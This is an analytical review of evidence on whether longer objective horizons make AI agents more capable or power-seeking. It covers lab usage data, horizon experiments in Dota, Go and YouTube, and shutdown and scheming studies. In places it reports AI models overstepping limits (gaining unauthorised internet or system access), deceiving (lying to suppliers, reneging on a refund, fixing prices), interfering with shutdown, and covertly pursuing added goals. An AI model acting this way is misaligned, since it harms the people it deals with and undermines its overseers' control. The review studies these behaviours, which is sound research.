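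Anthropic also values its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. By that measure, use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month, and from April it was worth more than the monthly payroll. List prices are higher than Anthropic's computing costs if it sells at a profit, and the payroll figure excludes pay in shares, which is probably a large part of what AI researchers earn. Still, the comparison shows that Anthropic gave its agents a great deal of computing capacity that it could have sold.

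In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work that the models counted as led by Claude. So Claude wrote nearly all the code while people led about three-quarters of the work. The share led by people is more relevant than the share of code to Barak and Edelman's view that people will keep supplying the long-range direction, and it fell by about a quarter in six months.

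In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as a plan for "closing the loop", in which each model helps build the next, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Building ever better AI is an open-ended objective, but so far it belongs to the company, and Claude can contribute through experiments that each end with a result. If the index keeps rising, Claude will increasingly choose which experiments come next, and the objective will depend less on the people who hold it.

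### Pauses and a withheld release

Autonomy also has drawbacks that only appear when something goes wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. They had not verified its repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

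OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. These are safety problems, but they also make an agent a poor product for a customer who hands over a day's work, so it is hard to tell how much revenue OpenAI gave up for safety alone.

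OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later in November and promoted it for complex professional projects such as building financial models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The failed tests had delayed the sale of agents for longer and harder tasks but had not changed the company's direction.

Anthropic bore similar costs. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft. Delays are expensive because, according to the Indian Express, Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, with minimum commitments of about $269 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

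Delaying a release can still cost less than releasing too early. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%. Each month of delay would then cost $560 million in sales. If releasing the model too early drove away customers who bring in 5% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion over a year, as much as it would lose from a six-month delay. Commercial self-interest can therefore justify pauses of the length seen in 2026, but it gives much less reason to stop for years. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development alone.

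### Longer tasks, autonomy or open-ended goals

Customers are paying for longer tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, so that users can move from a question to a multi-step job in the same conversation, as Rijo describes. In its filing, Anthropic presents chatbots, assistants inside a single application and "virtual collaborators" as three generations of product. A virtual collaborator accepts a goal and works on it independently for a long time. This description covers task length and autonomy, but not whether the goal has an end.

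Demand for autonomy comes with more conditions. In a survey reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval, 52.6% allowed some actions automatically and checked others, and 38.1% required approval for every action. Buyers seem to want to stop approving routine actions but keep approving those that could cost them a lot.

There is little sign of a market for open-ended objectives. The nearest examples are among the tool calls that Anthropic rated as most autonomous. Some agents regularly checked the health of computer systems, and others watched an inbox and alerted people to urgent messages. These jobs have no natural end, but each check is short and needs no long-term plan. Like the business agent that works month by month, these agents have a long-running instruction but a short objective horizon. Other agents traded cryptocurrency for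 profit, which is closer to Gwern's money pump, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

Anthropic charges usage fees and subscriptions, which don't depend on how the work turns out years later, so its pricing gives it no direct reward for systems that look that far ahead. But these data could easily miss some demand for such systems, because Anthropic analysed each tool call in isolation and could not reconstruct the plan it belonged to. A company pursuing ten-year profits through thousands of separate calls would look much like any other customer in the data.

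## Experiments that compare longer and shorter horizons

Experiments can test the effect of a longer horizon more directly than sales and usage data, which can't show how far ahead an agent's objective reaches. Researchers can lengthen a system's horizon, keep everything else the same and measure what changes. The cleanest examples come from games and from YouTube between 2017 and 2019. Studies of language models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed something else along with the horizon, such as the goal or the task's difficulty.

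### Rewards further ahead in Dota 2

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It beat the world champions in April 2019. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game. A neural network chose each action without searching through possible futures, so any foresight had to come from training.

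Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far ahead that training should look. They converted the effective horizon into game time by multiplying it by the length of a step, T:

$$H=\frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

They took a skilled version of the system with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training at several different horizons, including the original one for comparison. The change was therefore to the training horizon, while the game and the network stayed the same. Small changes in γ make a large difference to distant rewards:

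| Horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | Weight of a reward 12 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 72% | 2% |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 85% | 14% |
| 12 minutes | 0.9998 | 92% | 37% |

Longer horizons raised the system's win rate against the version it started from. The win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes, but with diminishing returns.

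The result is evidence against a strong reading of Barak and Edelman's Claim 4, that the learning signal may weaken exponentially as the training horizon grows, because OpenAI Five learned from rewards more than 5,000 steps away. But OpenAI helped it a lot by rewarding intermediate results such as collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues say was important, and by having it play an enormous number of simulated games. The test also began with a skilled agent, because Berner and colleagues did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. This fits the earlier point that Claim 4 applies more to weak systems than to strong ones.

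The system's style of play also changed in a way that fits the argument about investment. Early in training, it tended to choose large group fights over gathering resources for later, and it could not recover if it fell behind. Later, it gathered resources when it was behind. However, this change appeared over months of general training, not in the horizon test, and hand-written rules set the order in which the heroes bought items. In every version, the objective did not extend past the end of the game.

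A longer training horizon helped in Dota 2 partly because the game defines winning precisely. In the Camera Dropbox experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, agents trained with a long enough horizon learned to cheat. A longer horizon can therefore raise a system's score in both kinds of setting, but a higher score means better performance at the task only if the reward accurately measures that performance.

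### Go with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, provides a test of lookahead. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered both the full program and the network alone in a tournament. Without the search, the network played the move it rated most probable.

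The full program rated 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. If that relationship held across the whole gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

The full program also used far more computation than the network alone, because the search runs the network many times for each move. A larger network without search might have made up some of the difference in playing strength. The comparison measures the value of searching during play, but it leaves out the value of search in training, which had already improved the network. The program combined its network with search while it played the games it learned from, and training then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen (DeepMind, 2017).

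The network alone was still a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015, which implies that it would win about 38% of their games. This gives mixed support to Barak and Edelman's Claim 2, that people may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems. Without lookahead, the network kept much of the skill that search had produced, but it was far weaker than the network combined with search. Both had the same objective, to win the game, so the result doesn't show what effect a longer objective horizon would have.

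### YouTube's recommendations

Recommenders traditionally chose items by predicting a user's immediate response, such as a click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that used reinforcement learning instead and counted rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. In a live test, one change to the system increased the time people spent watching videos by 0.85%.

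The test didn't vary the horizon, so it doesn't show that a longer horizon caused this gain. In each live experiment, the old and new versions used the same reward function but differed in how the system learned from records of earlier recommendations. Those records contain the most data on items that older versions chose often, so a learner can mistake a frequent choice for a good one. In a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10, where the old system favoured the least valuable, a learner that corrected for this problem would choose the best item every time, compared with only 4.5% of the time for a learner that ignored it.

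On YouTube, the basic correction led people to watch 0.53% more videos but didn't significantly change their total watch time. Adapting it to pages with several recommendations then produced the 0.85% gain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved version became the control for the next, so the gains can't be added together.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-week experiment on YouTube that compared longer and shorter horizons. A small share of users received recommendations based on predicted long-term engagement, while a control group received recommendations based on immediate engagement. Both versions used the same network structure and the same information about users. The long-term version also counted engagement on later visits, up to a limit of several days, discounted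 according to the time between visits.

People who received the long-term recommendations had more engagement time in their sessions, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The system learned from later visits and then ranked videos by their predicted effect on those visits, so the test changed both the training horizon and the objective horizon. This test is the best evidence here that a longer horizon helps a deployed system get more of what it optimises. But it covered one platform for three weeks, and a company ran it on its own product. It also doesn't show why people stayed longer or whether they were glad they did.

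The same researchers ran simulations in which they could measure recommendation quality. In one, recommending at random produced a return of 159.9, the myopic recommender 163.6 and the best long-term recommender 167.6. The long-term recommender also chose items of higher average quality (−0.39 compared with −0.51). So a longer horizon need not make recommendations worse for users. The effect depends on whether people come back because of good items or merely habit-forming ones.

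Training a recommender on past records is harder over longer horizons, because a whole sequence of recommendations affects the result. If a new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, fully correcting for the difference gives that sequence 1,024 times its normal weight. A few lucky sequences can then dominate what the system learns. Chen and colleagues avoided this by ignoring differences in later recommendations and capping each example's weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their method and corrects for several steps at once. The difficulty gives companies a practical reason to keep the training horizon fairly short, even when they would like the recommender to plan for the following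 month.

### Whether longer horizons change what people like

A recommender can gain engagement by satisfying people's preferences or by changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared these effects in a simulation. The simulated users adjusted their tastes partly to fit what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes were also more predictable, so a recommender could gain more engagement by moving people toward those tastes.

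The myopic recommender maximised engagement at the current step, while the long-horizon one maximised it over the whole interaction. Carroll and colleagues also judged the items that users chose by how much those users would have valued them with their initial preferences, and with the preferences those users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
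|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, rewarded on all three measures | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

In this simulation, the ordinary long-horizon recommender gained 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

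In the last row, the researchers also rewarded the recommenders for respecting users' other preferences. The long-horizon version did best on the combined measure, giving up some engagement to do so. A longer horizon made the system better at pursuing whichever objective it had, so whether it was harmful or helpful depended on whether the objective was engagement alone or also included what the researchers wanted to protect.

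None of this shows how often real recommenders change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say that such systems may not do so in real settings. They also simulated both the users and the way the users' preferences changed.

### Language models with longer goals

An experiment could give a language model the same goal with a horizon of either one day or ten years and measure how many resources it tries to acquire in each case. The available studies come close to this in different ways, but in each one, something other than the horizon could explain the results.

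*CEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a simulated company, normally lasts 500 days but also has a 50-day version. In the shorter version, agents are told to maximise cash over the 50 days, so both the task length and the objective horizon change. No evaluated model finished with more cash than it started with. Since the shorter version requires less long-range planning, this suggests that such planning wasn't the agents' only weakness. But it is little evidence of what a competent agent would gain from a longer horizon. To test whether a 500-day objective makes agents invest more, we would first need agents that can make money over 50 days.

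Longer tasks may also make agents more likely to stray from their goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested strayed further from their assigned goals when they had to adapt over long periods while under pressure to do something else. The agents differed a lot from one another, but they didn't resist this pressure well. We would expect capable agents to resist it if success at long tasks brings persistent goals, as Soares argues. Since the length and the pressure both increased, we can't tell how much of the drift came from length alone. The agents also date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may keep to their goals better.

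In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the short task fixed and added or removed a long-term goal. In each of 400 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary job, usually involving software and files, and the researchers looked for covert attempts to pursue something else. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased such behaviour in all five agents tested. It affected the agents' tendency to misbehave more than anything else the researchers varied, including pressure and monitoring.

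This looks like strong evidence about objective horizon, but the added goals were not neutral. They included self-preservation, self-improvement and gaining influence over people. An agent that received one of these goals had been given both a longer horizon and a reason to seek power. To separate the two, researchers would need goals like these:

| | Ends with today's job | Lasts for years |
|---|---|---|
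| **Ordinary goal** | Keep today's report accurate | Keep the archive accurate |
| **Power-seeking goal** | Keep this copy running until the report is finished | Keep this copy running |

*SchemeArena* in effect compares an agent with no added goal to one with the goal in the bottom right cell. If an agent with the goal in the bottom left cell misbehaved just as much, the goal's content would explain the result better than its duration.

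The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Ruan and colleagues generated scenarios with the long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, then kept only those in which at least one model had misbehaved. This filter raises the measured rate of misbehaviour and favours scenarios in which the long-term goal makes a difference. It is sensible for a stress test, but the resulting rates don't measure how often agents would misbehave in ordinary use.

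Another approach is to compare a model's choices with and without later rounds. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested whether models avoid options that involve shutdown, deletion or limits on their capabilities, then repeated the test as a final round, after which the models could gain nothing more. If a model avoids deletion only to earn more later, it should stop doing so in the final round.

GPT-5's aversion to capability limits was no longer statistically significant in the final round, which *Beyond Mimicry* takes as partial support for the idea that the model cared about its future performance. This support is weaker than the loss of significance suggests, because the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16 while the p-value rose from about 0.00002 to 0.15. If these are ordinary two-sided tests, the uncertainty in the estimate more than doubled, which accounts for most of the lost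 significance. GPT-5's aversion to deletion and shutdown remained significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's aversion to deletion became slightly stronger. An aversion that persists in the final round, when the model has no future to protect, is more likely to be a habit from training than part of a long-range plan.

### Wording and role-play

Tests of resistance to shutdown are similarly hard to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. An agent might do this to keep itself running, to finish the task, or because it has inferred that finishing the task is the user's top priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised the last possibility in a 2025 forum post, cited in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), when they asked whether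 ambiguous instructions explained the apparent resistance. Telling the agent that shutdown takes priority over the task helps to separate these explanations. If the agent then stops interfering, it was probably trying to do what it had been asked.

Role-play also complicates the results because many tests ask a model what it would do in an imaginary situation. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses another language model to judge such answers for signs of power-seeking, deception or self-preservation. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference and must "ensure maximum positive impact on climate action". It has access to the attendee database and learns that influential skeptics may disrupt the event. A model might suggest removing the skeptics because it would really do so, or because the scene seems to call for a ruthless organiser. The word "maximum"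 also makes extreme answers look more like what the user asked for.

A forced choice gives even less information. The Qwen experiment asked a small model to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and according to its report, choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive for self-preservation. Prompts that state a long-term goal also need cautious interpretation. Language models have learned from many stories and arguments about machines that refuse to be turned off, so such a prompt may lead a model to imitate those machines without giving it any lasting objective. Behaviour in a realistic task, with real tools and no hint of a test, would be better evidence.

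The tests can also miss more important forms of resistance. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds shutdown requests to agents' tasks and measures whether they comply. An agent that persuaded its operator never to make the request would count as fully compliant. Preventing a request takes more foresight than refusing one, so such tests are least informative about the long-horizon agents that people worry about most. *ShutdownMod* also covers only goals stated in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. A low rate of resistance is therefore reassuring about how agents handle assigned tasks, but much less so about a system with a hidden objective.

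### Scores, watch time and influence

The Dota 2 and Go experiments are good evidence that a longer training horizon or more lookahead can improve performance, but a higher score isn't in itself a gain in influence. The program gets better at producing one outcome inside a game, and it affects the world outside only through what people do with the result. Resources in the game are useful for many goals within it, so gathering them resembles gaining power, but the program can't use them outside the game. Whether better performance brings influence depends on where people use the system.

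Extra watch time is a real gain in influence because it changes how people spend part of their day. Suppose a billion people each watch 30 minutes of video a day and a longer-horizon recommender adds 1%. Each person watches 18 more seconds, which adds up to 5 million hours a day. People were already watching 500 million hours a day with the myopic recommender, so in this example nearly all of the influence comes from the platform's size, and the longer horizon adds a little. The simulated changes in preferences would be a deeper kind of influence than extra watch time, since they could last after people stopped watching, but they are the less certain result.

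Neither kind of influence gives the recommender power of its own, because the revenue from the extra viewing goes to YouTube. Evidence that an agent resists shutdown also does not establish that it gathers power. Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues move from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "without extended argument". An agent might block a shutdown command only to finish its last calculation, without seeking further resources.

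A direct test would give equally capable agents the same goal for different lengths of time and let them acquire resources useful for many purposes, such as money, computing capacity or permissions. Researchers could then measure how much each agent acquires before its task ends, how much it tries to keep afterwards, and whether it gives up control when asked.

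## How reliably current agents carry out long tasks

An agent gains little from a distant goal if it fails partway. Most of the evidence on this concerns task length, which is a poor guide to how long an objective lasts. For example, keeping an archive accurate for ten years may take only an hour of work a week.

### How METR measures task length

The best-known figures are METR's "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how they are calculated. METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give an estimate of two hours. It then runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally, it fits a curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50%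 time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks are the hardest to divide among short-horizon components. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them.

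METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's o3 can complete, half the time, tasks that take a human about 110 minutes. It found that this "time horizon" had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 for the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

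METR has too few hard tasks to measure Opus 4.6's limit precisely. It can find a model's limit only if the model fails at some of them, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. If a model solves three out of five very long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time is largely a guess.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relying on press coverage of the report, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. But most of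 the human times in the new set are estimates, so the working-week figure is rougher than earlier ones.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

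Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

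### What half the time leaves out

A success rate of 50% is too low for most work that nobody checks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert it to other rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If its success rate halves every h hours, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

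$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured value was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The table compares Ord's model with a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through both measurements. The rows other than 50% and 80% are extrapolations.

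| Chance of success | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on a curve through both measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 hours | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The gap means that Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often, and long ones less often, than a constant failure rate would predict. If its failure rate had been constant and it had finished 80% of 27-minute tasks, it would have finished only 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes.

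One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the success rate halves with each extra hour of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 20 extra hours on the rest. Overall success then falls to 50% at about 3.2 hours. Ord's formula would put 80% success at 63 minutes, but the rate falls to 80% at 41 minutes because the difficult tasks cause most of the early failures. METR saw a similar split on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

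Noise may also account for some of the gap. The Opus 4.5 estimate had an upper limit above 20 hours, which METR thought was probably an artefact of limited data. The gap is much smaller for Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it an 80% figure of 4 hours, while a constant failure rate would predict about 5 hours from its 50% figure of 16 hours.

The split between tasks also limits what an agent gains from trying again. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. Under GPT-5's pattern, if the mixed third succeeds half the time, three attempts would raise success only from 50% to 62.5%. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, and a company can't rerun a five-year strategy from the beginning.

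### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are clearly specified and a computer can score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them a poor guide to real work. He cites differences that METR's own researchers listed: no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a software engineer may oversee projects that last for months or years.

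Results from AI developers' own research support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so the 46% in the first row would imply about 21% in the second. The agents did better than that, as Opus 4.5 did on METR's longer tasks. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that does well at long tasks in one part of a project may still need a person for another.

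Naam compares these data with similar figures from Google. At 80% reliability, he puts the task length at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference in ability, but this explains only part of the gap.

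Progress on the real tasks has still been rapid, since the success rate on the longest ones nearly tripled in seven months. But the data show that agents cannot yet be trusted with every kind of week-long task.

### Small errors over many steps

METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often had the skill for each step of a task but couldn't carry out the whole sequence. Sinha and colleagues calculated in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that if a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p.

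| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Part of the growth in METR's figures may come from improvements this small.

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the necessary facts, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones answered the first turn perfectly. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make new mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. Larger models still showed this effect,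 but letting models reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

The formula also assumes that every mistake is final, which is too pessimistic for agents that can run tests and correct their code. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. This fits Soares's view that long tasks require getting past obstacles. But models that are better at most things would do well on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes better repairs.

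### Running a shop

Business simulations test whether an agent can keep many easy decisions consistent. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in money and goods at the end, compared with about $840 for a person who tried it once, but the model's worst run ended below the starting $500.

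Every model failed in some runs. A typical failure began when a model assumed an order had arrived before it had, tried to sell goods it didn't have and misread the result. In one run, Claude decided its business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Models rarely recovered from such episodes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

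Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to Vending-Bench, covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned it into about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so both models made a profit but earned far less than they could have. These results are better than those in *CEO-Bench*, where no evaluated model made money over 50 days, perhaps because a vending machine is a much simpler business.

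The failures also changed. Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after a year. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and arranged to fix prices in a version with several competing machines. This looks more like pursuing the assigned goal without scruple than losing track of the task. The instruction encouraged such behaviour, and the model may have known it was in a simulation, but the result still shows that an agent can become more consistent over a long task without becoming safer.

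In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to below $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to nearly anyone who argued for one, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. At one point, it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

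In a second phase, later models mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave them better tools for tracking customers and costs, and it credited much of the improvement to making the agent follow fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. The gains from fixed procedures support the view that people can supply some of the consistency a long task needs. But staff could still talk the shop's agent into bad deals, which matters for influence because an agent's competitors have reason to exploit such weaknesses.

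### Drift, wrong goals and incoherence

An agent can fail at a long task because it pursues the wrong goal or because it stops pursuing any goal consistently. An agent with the first problem could still gain power, but the second makes that much harder because gaining power takes many steps that add up.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* tested agents in simulated stock trading by assigning them one goal and then pressuring them toward another. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added support, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift tended to occur as agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern the preceding text contained. An agent that drifts for this reason is copying its recent behaviour, so its drift is poor evidence of a hidden objective.

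*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines the same question more generally, by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

$$\text{ERROR}=\text{BIAS}^2+\text{VARIANCE}$$

Bias is the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the error that changes. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error due to variance. Suppose a multiple-choice question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0%. A model that picks evenly among the three wrong answers is wrong just as often, but its incoherence is 33% if the chosen answer is counted as 1 and the others as 0.

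*The Hot Mess of AI* covers multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance (inconsistency across repeated attempts), even after controlling for task difficulty. The effect of model size was mixed. In some settings, variance made up a larger share of errors in larger models, and in a small artificial environment, it came to dominate as models grew. The paper therefore predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

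One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that incoherence is the share of total error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.04, total error falls by 85%, but incoherence rises from 25% to 67%.

The measure can also count occasional sabotage as noise. Suppose an agent does honest work in nine runs out of ten and deliberately inserts a flaw in the tenth. On a pass-or-fail task, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%. A system that performs well in tests to hide a distant goal is even harder to detect this way, because it makes few errors to analyse.

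A weak but consistent tendency can also matter more over time than at any one step. If an agent moves one unit toward a wrong goal 55% of the time and one unit away from it 45% of the time, variance makes up 99% of its error on a single step. After 1,000 independent steps, it will have moved about 100 units toward the wrong goal, give or take 31, and variance will make up only 9% of the error. *The Hot Mess of AI* found the opposite pattern in real models, perhaps because an early random mistake affects everything that follows. This is good evidence about how models usually failed on the tasks the paper covered, but those tasks were short compared with a plan that takes years.

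### Objectives that last for years

No benchmark tests an agent on an objective that spans years of real time. If the length of the tasks that agents complete half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, that growth would take more than three years. Both estimates are extrapolations from tasks with clear answers, and even a system that reached a working year would fail half of the tasks of that length.

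For an agent that works alone, repairing mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. Over five years of weekly jobs, an agent that fails at 20% of them but repairs 99% of its failures has a 59% chance of getting to the end. An agent that fails at only 1% but can't repair anything has a 7% chance. METR's figures are weak evidence of which kind current agents resemble, because few of the tasks penalize mistakes.

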